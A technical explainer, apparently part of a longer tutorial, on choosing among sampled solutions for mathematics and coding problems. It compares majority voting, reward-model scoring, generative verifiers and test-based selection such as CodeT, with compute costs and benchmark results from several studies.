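The compute that goes into a check could have produced more candidates. Singhi and colleagues give a simple cost formula for the case where one model does both jobs. Let S be the number of candidates, V the number of checks per candidate, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. The total cost, measured in solutions, is

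C = S(1 + λV).

Their trained verifier had a budget of twice as many tokens per check as per solution, so λ = 2. A candidate with one check then costs 3 units and a candidate with four checks costs 9. With 90 units to spend, the choices look like this:

| Checks per candidate | Candidates | Coverage if p = 0.2 | Coverage if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1 | 30 | 99.9% | 45% |
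| 4 | 10 | 89% | 18% |

On the easier problem, four checks per candidate reduce coverage by about 11 points, and choosing better among the ten candidates could make up for that. On the harder one, coverage falls from 84% to 18%, so checking can select a correct answer at most 18% of the time. Majority vote may gain nothing from the higher coverage, though, because at p = 0.02 a wrong answer can easily be more common than the right one.

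Singhi and colleagues compared majority vote with best-of-N using 32 checks per candidate. They tested both on 128 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and verifier. Best-of-N matched majority vote with a quarter as many candidates. But when they counted all the compute, including the checks, best-of-N needed eight times as much to match majority vote and 128 times as much to beat majority vote's best result by 3.8%, a gain of at most five problems.

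The pattern was similar for QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME competition, where checking needed four times the compute to match majority vote and 16 times to gain 2.5%. Checking helped most on hard problems. With Llama on the 2024 AIME, it nearly doubled the accuracy of majority vote, using 256 times the compute. Majority vote stops improving at around 128 candidates on MATH, so compute beyond that point has few uses other than checking.

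They also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between candidates and checks. The best number of candidates rose as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per candidate as C^0.39, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.7 times as many candidates and about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

Majority vote adds no model compute to sampling, and a scalar ORM adds very little. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a scalar ORM with written checks at equal compute on the 2025 AIME. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the scalar scorer 1.5 billion. Generating 32 candidates took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and scoring them all added 2%. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations to write one check of each candidate, more than it took to generate the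 candidates.

With about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, a developer can have 32 candidates with scalar scores or eight candidates with two written checks each. The 32 candidates gave better results. Two written checks per candidate outperformed scalar scores only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The difference in waiting time is larger than the difference in operations because a model can read a finished solution far faster than it can write a check. On one processor, scoring 32 candidates took 1.7 seconds, and checking each of them twice took 57 minutes.

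The scalar scorer did not achieve this by itself. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 candidates solved 60.8% of the problems, while majority vote solved 66.6%. Montgomery and colleagues got 69.1% by combining the two. They averaged the scores of the candidates that share an answer and subtracted a penalty of 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of candidates with that answer. At N = 32, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for an answer that appears ten times. Heimdall's scores went through the same kind of adjustment, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it is less fair on model size. A verifier with 21 times as many parameters uses roughly 21 times as much compute per token, which explains most of the 76-fold difference in compute between one written check and one scalar score. A small generative verifier would narrow the gap, though its checks might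 be worse.

### When more checks help

Repeating a check removes errors that vary from one analysis to the next, but not errors that most analyses share. Iyengar measured shared errors by having eight language model judges accept or reject solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Taking a majority of several verdicts makes this worse. If each call accepts a particular wrong answer with probability 0.75, a majority of nine calls accepts it with probability 0.95. On MATH500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. When half the candidates are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 64.7% to 64.1%. This share falls whenever more calls raise wrong acceptances proportionally more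 than correct ones.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. The best split of compute therefore differs between the two benchmarks. Iyengar assumed that a judge call takes as much compute as a candidate and compared fixed rules with the best split in hindsight. Always using one call lost 0.1 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on GPQA, while always using nine lost 1.7 and 3.8. Singhi and colleagues' exponents, adapted to this setting, nearly matched the best split on MATH500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Iyengar instead proposes labeling a small set of problems first and measuring how often the judges are wrong.

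These results apply to majority verdicts. An average of probabilities keeps more information, since a wrong answer accepted in 75% of analyses still ranks below a correct one accepted in 95%. But a wrong answer accepted in nearly all of them will rank near the top under either rule.

A system can also check only some of the candidates. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) considers a policy that ranks candidates with a noisy, low-compute reward model, then decides which ones to check with a compute-heavy verifier and when to generate more instead.

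### The training label is still the outcome

Training often rewards only the verdict, even when the scorer first writes an analysis of the reasoning. For example, the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues reaches the correct answer despite a garbled second step. If the label comes from the final answer, an *AgentV-RL* check that includes an objection to this step and ends in "False" receives a reward of −1, while one that misses the problem and ends in "True" receives 1. Yet *AgentV-RL* instructs the verifier to reject a solution if any step contains an error.

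The same problem arises with wrong answers. An analysis may object to a correct step, miss the real mistake and still reach the right verdict. Both Singhi and colleagues and *Generative Verifiers* filtered their training analyses by verdict alone, so such an analysis would pass. Zhang and colleagues report that when a model wrote its analyses without a reference solution, many were still poor after filtering, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. Giving the model a reference solution improved the analyses and the verifier trained on them, but the individual steps of each analysis still had no labels.

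## Choosing among solutions to mathematics problems

Most test problems in mathematics have a short final answer, often a single integer, and software can tell when two solutions agree on it. A selector can therefore use the number of solutions that reach each answer as well as the reward model's scores. Forty solutions to one problem may reach only three different answers, so the system can choose an answer first and then one of the solutions that reach it.

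Grouping solutions by final answer is easy on GSM8K, where every answer is an integer and an exact text match is enough. Contest answers also include fractions and roots, so the software has to treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same answer. A solution that hits the length limit before it reaches an answer gets no vote.

### Three rules for using the scores

With comparable answers, a system can use an outcome reward model's scores in at least three ways:

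- **Highest score.** Return the candidate with the highest score. This is plain best-of-N.
- **Vote among the top-scored few.** Keep the m candidates with the highest scores and return their most common answer.
- **Score-weighted vote.** Add up the scores behind each answer and return the answer with the largest total.

In symbols, where candidate yᵢ ends in answer aᵢ, the score-weighted vote returns

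â = argmax over a of Σ s(x, yᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a).

Majority vote is the special case in which every score is 1.

The three rules can give three different answers. Here are six invented candidates for the problem about John's age, whose correct answer is 14. Candidate A doubles 10 and then subtracts 3.

| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 0.92 |
| B | 14 | 0.85 |
| C | 14 | 0.80 |
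| D | 20 | 0.60 |
| E | 20 | 0.58 |
| F | 20 | 0.55 |

The highest-score rule returns 17. A vote among the top three returns 14, by two votes to one. The score-weighted vote returns 20, as majority vote would, because 20 has a total score of 1.73, compared with 1.65 for 14 and 0.92 for 17.

The highest-score rule failed because it relies on a single score, and the scorer overrated one candidate. The weighted vote failed because three candidates answered 20 and only two answered 14. For 14 to win, the average score of its candidates would have to be more than 1.5 times the average for 20. The averages are 0.825 and 0.577, a ratio of 1.43.

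Voting among the m highest-scoring solutions is the same as the highest-score rule when m = 1 and majority vote when m = 6. When m = 5, the answers 14 and 20 tie. The right m depends on how much the developer trusts the scorer, and the developer can choose it by testing several values on problems with known answers.

The first two rules use only the order of the scores, but the weighted vote also depends on their size. Suppose the developer had trained the scorer on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, from a generator that is right 80% of the time. As explained earlier, this divides the odds behind each score by four. The six scores keep their order but become 0.74, 0.59, 0.50, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.23. The totals are then 0.74 for 17, 1.09 for 14 and 0.76 for 20, so the weighted vote returns 14. A scorer trained on pairs is even harder to use this way, because its scores contain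 an arbitrary constant for each problem. Adding a large constant to every score turns the weighted vote into majority vote. If the scores are negative, each extra vote lowers an answer's total.

An ORM reads each candidate alone, so counting votes adds information that its scores lack.

### Early results on grade-school problems

Cobbe and colleagues used the highest-score rule in their main experiment in 2021. A generator with 6 billion parameters, plus a scorer of the same size choosing among 100 solutions, solved slightly more GSM8K problems than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that gave one answer. However, the smaller system used more computation per problem. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing one with the large model, and scoring them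 roughly doubles that.

They also tried a vote among the top-scored few. With 100 candidates, the best number of voters was between three and five. With 3,200 candidates it was about 30, which is around 1% of them. A small group of voters gives some protection against a wrong solution that happens to score well, and there are more of those in a larger sample. (The highest-score rule itself became less accurate beyond 400 candidates.)

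In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared an ORM with majority vote. Their generator had 70 billion parameters and produced 96 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. They chose an answer by score-weighted vote, then returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer. The table gives the percentage of problems with a wrong final answer. The few-shot model had five worked examples in its prompt, and the supervised model was fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Reinforcement learning here means further training on the model's own solutions that reached the correct answer.

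| Generator | One answer, temperature zero | Majority vote | ORM-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 54.3 | 41.5 | 27.8 |
| Supervised | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| Few-shot, then reinforcement learning | 36.4 | 23.5 | 16.6 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |

For all four generators, the ORM removed between 29% and 34% of the errors that remained after majority voting. For the supervised model, voting cut the error of a single answer by 18.8 percentage points, and the ORM cut it by another 7.5. For the few-shot model, the ORM reduced the error slightly more than voting did.

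The few-shot comparison is a little unfair to majority vote, because the ORM was trained using the reference answers to about 7,100 problems and the few-shot generator had used only five. But the two generators trained by reinforcement learning had already learned from those reference answers, and the ORM still cut their error rates by 6 to 7 points. Access to the answers therefore can't explain the whole gain.

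For the supervised model, choosing the single highest-scoring solution was about one point worse than the weighted vote. It would still have beaten majority vote by about 6.5 points, so most of the benefit on these problems came from the scores rather than the voting.

### Declining to answer

A tutoring program may do better to give no answer than a wrong one. Because an ORM's score is an estimate of correctness, the system can select a candidate as usual and withhold it if its score is below a threshold. A developer sets the threshold by deciding what share of problems the system may leave unanswered.

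Uesato and colleagues found that using the ORM to choose which 30% of problems to skip cut the supervised model's error on the rest about fivefold, which would take it from 14.8% to about 3%. A process reward model did about as well, cutting error from 14.1% to 2.7%. Out of 1,000 problems, the system with the ORM would get 148 wrong if it answered them all. If it skipped 300, it would get about 21 of the other 700 wrong. The skipped problems would therefore include about 127 that it would have got wrong and 173 that it would have got right. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

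Abstention helped less with the few-shot model trained by reinforcement learning, reducing its error about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that this model's faulty reasoning steps made its answers harder for the scorer to judge, but they did not test this.

A threshold compares scores across problems, which best-of-N never does, so the arbitrary constant in a pairwise score is a problem here too. The number of candidates also matters, because the highest of 100 scores tends to be higher than the highest of ten. A threshold chosen with ten candidates will let more wrong answers through when the system samples 100.

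The share of votes for the winning answer can serve as a confidence measure without any scorer, but a model may repeat the same mistake in most of its samples. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) instead takes one answer from each of several independently trained models, in the hope that they make different mistakes, and abstains when too few of them agree.

### When a scorer beats the vote

Majority vote is hard to beat when most candidates are right. A scorer is most useful when the correct answer is present but outnumbered. Korman (2026) measured the two cases separately in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*.

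His scorer is a language model trained to write the reasoning when given the problem and the answer. It scores a candidate by how probable the candidate's reasoning is, averaged over its tokens, given the problem and the candidate's own answer. Unlike a standard ORM, it doesn't predict whether a solution is correct, but its training does depend on outcome labels. It learns to reproduce reasoning from solutions with correct answers, and a second loss pushes the average log-probability of correct solutions above that of incorrect ones by a set margin.

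Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, then used it to generate 32 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. He kept the 472 problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, since every selector does equally well on the others. The table shows the percentage of these problems on which each method chose a correct solution.

| Selector | Correct solutions in the minority (141 problems) | Correct solutions in the majority (331 problems) | All (472 problems) |
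|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 38.3 | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| Majority vote | 19.3 | 99.7 | 75.4 |
| Random choice | 21.7 | 84.8 | 63.8 |

The overall difference between the scorer and the vote is within the noise, but only because two large effects nearly cancel. The scorer solved about 27 more problems than the vote where correct solutions were in the minority, and about 23 fewer where they were in the majority. If these rates held for other sets of problems, the scorer would solve more than the vote whenever correct solutions were in the minority on more than about 27% of problems, compared with 30% in this set.

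The scorer had a much larger advantage over majority vote on Korman's second task, Countdown, in which the model has to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The scorer chose a correct solution in 96.9% of cases, compared with 75.3% for majority vote. On the problems where correct solutions were in the minority, the figures were 92.9% and 38.8%. But Countdown is an unusual test because each answer is a complete expression, which reveals much more of the reasoning than a single number does. A program can also check the answer by doing the arithmetic, so a real system would not need a scorer. Choosing the candidate with the shortest reasoning also beat the vote on Countdown, at 86.9%, but did worse than the vote on GSM8K.

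In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on contest problems, using a score that needs no training. They choose the candidate whose later tokens the generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, produced with the most confidence, as measured by the spread of its next-token probabilities. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the figures are percentages of problems solved.

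| Contest | Average single candidate | Majority vote | Most confident candidate | Coverage at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 45.3 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 50.0 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 56.7 |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 34.8 | 52.3 |

On the AIME, voting added more than 15 points and beat the confidence score. On HMMT, voting added at most one point, while the confidence score added about five or six. Coverage was far above the accuracy of both methods on all four contests, so a better selector could add much more.

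A user can't tell in advance whether the correct answer is in the minority. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting over 64 samples gave lower expected accuracy than taking one sample on most problems in a hard science benchmark. Two rules for deciding from a few samples when to vote did not prevent this loss.

A second opinion can change the result of a vote when the lead is narrow. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), a verifier's own answer replaces one of seven sampled answers. The replacement can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so it can't overturn a lead of three or more. On the 158 of 570 cases where the lead was two or less, a strong verifier raised accuracy by 15 points, which is a gain of about 4 points over all 570. A system could save computation by calling the verifier only in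 the close cases.

Scores can also save computation by ending sampling early. A system can return the first candidate whose score passes a threshold, while a voting system must keep sampling until one answer leads by some margin. Korman compared the two at equal numbers of samples on the mixed GSM8K problems. With about two samples per problem, the score threshold reached 74.7% and the vote 69.4%. With about four, the figures were 75.2% and 74.6%. The score's advantage on this benchmark is therefore mostly at very small N.

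### Harder contests and newer models

GSM8K is easy for current models, so harder contests are a better test of whether ORMs are still useful. Yu and colleagues tested their *TrajSelector* scorer on six contest sets with 260 problems in total. Qwen3-8B generated 32 solutions for each problem. The scorer rates individual steps and averages the ratings, but all its training labels come from final answers. The table gives the number of problems solved. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 problems meant to be harder than the AIME.

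| Selector | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | BeyondAIME (100) | All six sets (260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17 | 12 | 17 | 104 |
| *AceMath* reward model, 7B | 19 | 13 | 21 | 110 |
| Majority vote | 20 | 17 | 25 | 124 |
| *TrajSelector*, 0.6B | 21 | 18 | 31 | 137 |
| Oracle selection | 24 | 22 | 46 | 168 |

*TrajSelector* solved 13 more problems than majority vote, closing about 30% of the gap between the vote and an oracle. It gained only one problem on each AIME, and almost half of the total gain came from BeyondAIME. With differences this small, another set of samples could easily change the result for a single contest. However, the average advantage over the six sets was positive for every number of candidates that Yu and colleagues tested: 4.3 points with five candidates, 7.2 with ten, 2.8 with 16 and 4.6 with 32.

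The *AceMath* model is a more conventional ORM, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Selecting with it solved 14 fewer problems than majority vote and only six more than random choice, although it has more than ten times as many parameters as the *TrajSelector* scorer. It dates from 2024, before the release of Qwen3, so it can't have been trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions. The *TrajSelector* scorer was trained on Qwen3-8B's attempts and also takes that model's internal representations as input. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed, but Toshniwal and colleagues also attributed the poor result of Qwen2.5-Math's reward model to its unfamiliarity with the generator.

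Combining scores with votes seems safer than choosing the solution with the highest score. When Montgomery and colleagues tested both methods on the 2025 AIME, only the combination beat majority vote. Uesato and colleagues had earlier beaten majority vote comfortably on GSM8K by choosing the highest-scoring solution. The newer generators are much stronger, so majority vote is harder to beat, and choosing by score alone can override a correct majority if the reward model overrates a single wrong solution.

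Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much a selector could improve on a majority vote for problems from newer contests. They gave 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 to three open reasoning models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. A majority vote over 16 solutions was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one solution was right in 87.7%, so even a perfect selector would have gained only 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 solutions only 43% of the time, so no selector could have fixed most of the errors.

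They did not test a trained ORM, but their earlier experiments included a related check. The model that wrote the solutions judged each of the five most common answers four times. The system replaced the majority answer only if all four verdicts on it were negative and exactly one other answer had four positive verdicts. This gained 0.1 points. When a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the five leading answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test problems and fell by 1.1 on the development problems.

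Methods that produce new answers are not limited by coverage. Ma and Zhang asked the models to write eight programs that compute the answer, and replaced the majority answer when at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. It may still be better to use the extra computation to run a stronger generator. Correcting the weakest model's vote over 16 solutions with eight answers from Qwen3-30B, the best of the three models, raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a vote over those eight answers alone reached 84.0%.

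None of these experiments covers the strongest closed systems of 2026, so it is unclear whether a separate scorer still helps them. The most a scorer could add over majority voting is the gap between a system's coverage and its majority-vote accuracy, which a developer can measure on problems with known answers. Training a good scorer may become harder as generators improve, because it requires wrong solutions and a stronger generator would make fewer mistakes on the same problems. Developers would then need harder problems with reliable reference answers.

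## Choosing among candidate programs

Two correct programs for the same task may share no lines, so a majority vote over program texts rarely works. A selector can instead run every candidate on the same input and compare the outputs, or check each output directly if the correct one is available. The training labels for an outcome reward model (ORM) also come from test results.

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and the generator writes this Python function:

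```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is correct for lists of odd length. For an even length, the median is the average of the two middle values, but this function returns the upper one. Given [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

If the problem statement includes two examples, [7] → 7 and [3, 1, 2] → 2, both this function and a correct program pass them, so a selector that uses only these results can't tell the two apart. Some even-length lists don't help either. For [1, 5, 5, 9], both programs return 5. A scorer that takes the code as input has a better chance of distinguishing them. The function has no averaging step and no separate case for even-length lists, and an ORM may have learned from failed attempts at similar tasks to associate these omissions with incorrect programs.

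### Visible, hidden and model-written tests

*Visible tests* are the examples in the problem statement, so a selector can use them. *Hidden tests* decide whether a contest or benchmark counts a program as correct, so a selector must not use them. *Model-written tests* are tests that a language model writes from the problem description. Their number is limited only by the available compute, but their expected outputs may be wrong.

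Problems usually come with few visible tests. CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, has 165 problems in its test set, with an average of 1.7 visible tests each. The correctness check uses about 200 more tests per problem.

Developers can still use the hidden tests of old problems to label an ORM's training examples.

### Filtering and grouping by behaviour

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system from DeepMind that wrote up to millions of candidates for a contest problem and could submit ten. To keep the candidates varied, the developers had it write half of them in Python and half in C++, and they put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts. It then chose its submissions in two steps:

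1. Run every candidate on the visible tests and discard those that fail.
2. Group the remaining candidates by how they behave when run, and choose submissions from the groups.

The second step needs inputs but no expected outputs, because it only compares the candidates with one another.

In an invented example with ten candidates for the median task, five sort the list and return the middle element, as above, three are correct, and two handle even lengths properly but don't sort the list. The visible test [3, 1, 2] removes the two that don't sort, because they return 1. On [4, 1, 3, 2], five of the remaining eight return 3 and the three correct ones return 2.5.

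With ten submissions, the system can send one program from each group and solve the problem. A best-of-N system returns only one program, and if it takes that program from the largest group, it returns the faulty function. Grouping by behaviour is therefore a form of majority vote and fails in the same way.

### Agreement between programs and tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, added model-written tests to this kind of grouping. Their method works as follows:

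1. The generator writes N programs.
2. The same model receives the function header, an empty body and the start of a test, and writes many pairs of an input and an expected output.
3. The system runs every program on every test.
4. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the group with the highest score.

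A group scores highly if it contains many programs that behave the same way and pass many of the tests. Suppose the model writes five tests for the ten median candidates. Four are correct ([7] → 7, [3, 1, 2] → 2, [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5 and [10, 20] → 15), and one is faulty ([1, 2, 3, 4] → 3).

| Group | Programs | Tests passed out of four | Score | Score with the faulty test added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
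| Correct | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Returns the middle element | 5 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| Forgets to sort | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The correct programs win with four tests even though they are outnumbered, but a single faulty test reverses the result. Chen and colleagues assume that the model samples programs and tests independently and that incorrect programs rarely agree with one another. The example breaks both assumptions because a model that misunderstands medians may well make the same mistake in its programs and its tests.

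The method still worked well on simple tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with code-davinci-002, OpenAI's strongest Codex model at the time. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python tasks, and APPS contains problems from coding websites.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Single program | CodeT | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1 | 67.7 | 84.5 |
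| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 59.4 |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 13.9 |

CodeT closed about 42% of the gap between single-program accuracy and coverage on HumanEval, but only 11% on CodeContests and 4% on the hardest part of APPS. Writing a correct test for a contest problem often means solving the problem for the test's input, so the tests get worse as the problems get harder. On HumanEval, choosing a program from the largest group without using expected outputs reached 55.1%, so the expected outputs contributed more than half of CodeT's 18.8-point gain.

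Researchers still use CodeT as a baseline. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran it with up to 500 model-written tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval. The limit was only 100 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, because generating tests for its longer problems takes much more computation. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's idea to the model-written tests themselves, using their agreement with a set of candidate programs to decide which to keep.

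### Scorers that read the program

Running unknown code also has practical drawbacks. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that a generated program can do arbitrary damage, for example by manipulating files, and that tests may not be available. Their scorer, CodeRanker, predicts whether a program is correct without running it. It also learns to predict the type of error, such as reading past the end of a list, from labels that give more information about what went wrong than "fail" does.

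CodeRanker raised the accuracy of several generators on APPS, HumanEval and MBPP. Chen and colleagues compare their 65.8% on HumanEval with CodeRanker's 42.7%, but the gap is weak evidence about the two selection methods because their newer generator already solved 47.0% with a single program.

A scorer can also receive the results of running the code. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) describes an earlier system, LEVER, which takes the task description, the program and its execution result as input. For the median function, the scorer would receive the output 3 for the input [1, 2, 3, 4]. It would have no expected output to compare this with, but the error is easier to detect with the result than from the code alone.

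Simple outcome labels can be enough to train a useful scorer for short programs. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang and colleagues trained an ORM on attempts at only 384 MBPP problems. The ORM chose better than chance on the 500 test problems.

More recently, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested in *Aletheia* how well a scorer can judge programs without running them. They trained language models to read two to five programs for a contest problem, write out their reasoning and name the best one. They rewarded the model for choosing the one program in each set that passed all the tests, so the training label still came from the test outcome.

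In the training sets, each incorrect program passed at most half of its tests. The evaluation sets made the choice harder. One used programs from larger generators, another used incorrect programs that passed between 70% and 90% of their tests, and a third used programs altered to exploit known biases in language-model judges. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the full training method at three model sizes. Choosing at random would be correct 32.1% of the time.

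| Evaluation set | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of programs as in training | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger generators | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Nearly correct programs | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| Altered programs | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |

Nearly correct programs were the hardest to judge for models of every size. The median function is one of these if most of its tests use odd-length lists. This is a serious limitation because a good generator's wrong programs are often nearly correct. The 14-billion-parameter model depended heavily on long reasoning. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues cut the training limit from 16,384 tokens to 4,096, its average over the four sets fell from 80.5% to 62.7%.

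Large models can be trained with less compute on a fixed collection of good and bad verdicts, whereas the full method generates new verdicts throughout training. At 14 billion parameters, the fixed-collection version used about a fifth as much compute per training step and scored 6.7 points lower on average, but no lower on nearly correct programs. At 1.5 billion parameters, it often failed to give a readable verdict and did worse than guessing.

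They also tried 21 scorers on a standard best-of-N task. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random choice solved 15.6% of the problems, and an oracle solved 26.2%. The scorers solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best of them closed about 87% of the gap between random choice and the oracle without running any programs. This is a much larger share than any selector discussed so far achieved in mathematics. But the largest scorers had twice as many parameters as the generator and started from models trained to reason at length. Those models may have been better at programming than the generator, in which case using them to write the programs could have solved more problems.

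### Finding inputs that separate the candidates

A selector that runs programs needs inputs on which right and wrong candidates produce different outputs. Random inputs often don't do this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, found that voting on the outputs for 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs worked far better on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) than voting on the outputs for 64 random inputs. Neither vote used the expected outputs, and the benchmark's inputs did better because they exposed more mistakes.

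One method trains a language model to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The model receives the problem and both programs, runs the programs on inputs it chooses, and uses the results to write a small program that generates a test input. During reinforcement learning, the reward is 1 if the candidates' outputs differ on that input, 0 if they agree, and −1 if the input violates the problem's constraints.

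For each of these inputs, the selector groups the candidates by output and gives one vote to every member of the largest group. It returns the candidate with the most votes across all inputs.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved when this selector and others choose among 64 programs from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. OJBench and ICPC-Eval contain harder contest problems than the other established benchmarks, and the Codeforces set is a new collection from the contest site of that name.

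| Benchmark (problems) | Random choice | Scalar reward model | CodeT | Vote on random inputs | Vote on targeted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (307) | 62.8 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (175) | 66.2 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench (232) | 28.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval (118) | 16.6 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| Codeforces (64) | 33.2 | 32.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

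The scalar reward model did no better than random choice on three of the five benchmarks and barely better on a fourth. However, it was a Skywork model trained on general preferences between answers. The comparison did not include the *CodeScaler* or *Aletheia* scorers, which were trained on test results.

Targeted inputs gave the best result in every row. Their lead over random inputs ranged from less than one point on OJBench to about six points on Codeforces, where six points is four problems. With programs from a larger generator, the lead on OJBench grew to 4.4 points. Both the method and the training contributed to the gain. With 64 inputs and the larger generator, an untrained model doing the same job raised accuracy on OJBench from 37.1% to 43.3%, and the trained model raised it to 47.3%.

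The comparison gave each method that runs code 512 inputs or tests per problem, but it did not give them equal computation. Each targeted input required a separate run in which the model reasoned and executed code over several turns. For random inputs, the model can write a generator program once and use it to produce many inputs. The advantage of targeted inputs would therefore be smaller if all methods were limited to the same amount of computation.

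A good input also doesn't show which output is right. The list [4, 1, 3, 2] separates the correct median programs from the faulty ones. Of the ten candidates, three return the correct median, 2.5, but five return 3 and two return 2, so the vote still selects 3. An ORM could help by scoring the three correct programs higher, as it can for a minority answer in mathematics.

### Combining test results with a reader

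Tests and a scorer that reads code tend to make different mistakes. Tests miss a fault every time if none of them exercises it, while the scorer may detect the fault in one program and miss it in another that behaves identically. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined the two for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*.

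One part of their system is a 4-billion-parameter judge, which reads the specification and a candidate and gives three verdicts. Its score is the share of verdicts that say "Yes". The other part writes five tests from the specification without seeing any candidates. The system groups candidates that pass and fail the same tests, then scores each group:

group score = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × highest judge score in the group.

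It takes the group with the highest score and returns the candidate in it that the judge rates highest.

Suppose the middle-element function passes two of the four correct median tests and the judge gives it 1, while a correct program passes all four but gets only 0.67 from the judge. Their group scores are 0.70 and 0.87, so the correct program is selected despite the judge's mistake. If all four tests had used odd-length lists, both programs would have passed every test and been in the same group, and the judge's scores would have led to the wrong choice.

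Yang and colleagues sampled ten candidates per problem from each of nine models, including GPT-5. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved. The first row gives the result for a single answer generated at temperature zero.

| Selector | VerilogEval-v2 (156 problems) | ResBench (56 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| CodeT, tests written by the generator | 54.7 | 58.7 |
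| CodeT, tests written by GPT-5 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Tests alone | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Judge alone | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| Judge that sees the test results | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| Judge and tests, combined at the end | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| Coverage | 71.3 | 77.8 |

Hiding the test results from the judge improved accuracy by about 4.5 points on both benchmarks. On VerilogEval-v2, showing the judge the results was worse than using no tests at all. The judge tended to approve candidates that passed the tests, even if they contained errors the tests missed, and to reject candidates that failed because of a faulty test.

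Yang and colleagues added execution results to the prompt of a judge trained without them. A scorer trained with execution results could learn when to discount them, so this finding does not show that systems like LEVER are a bad idea.

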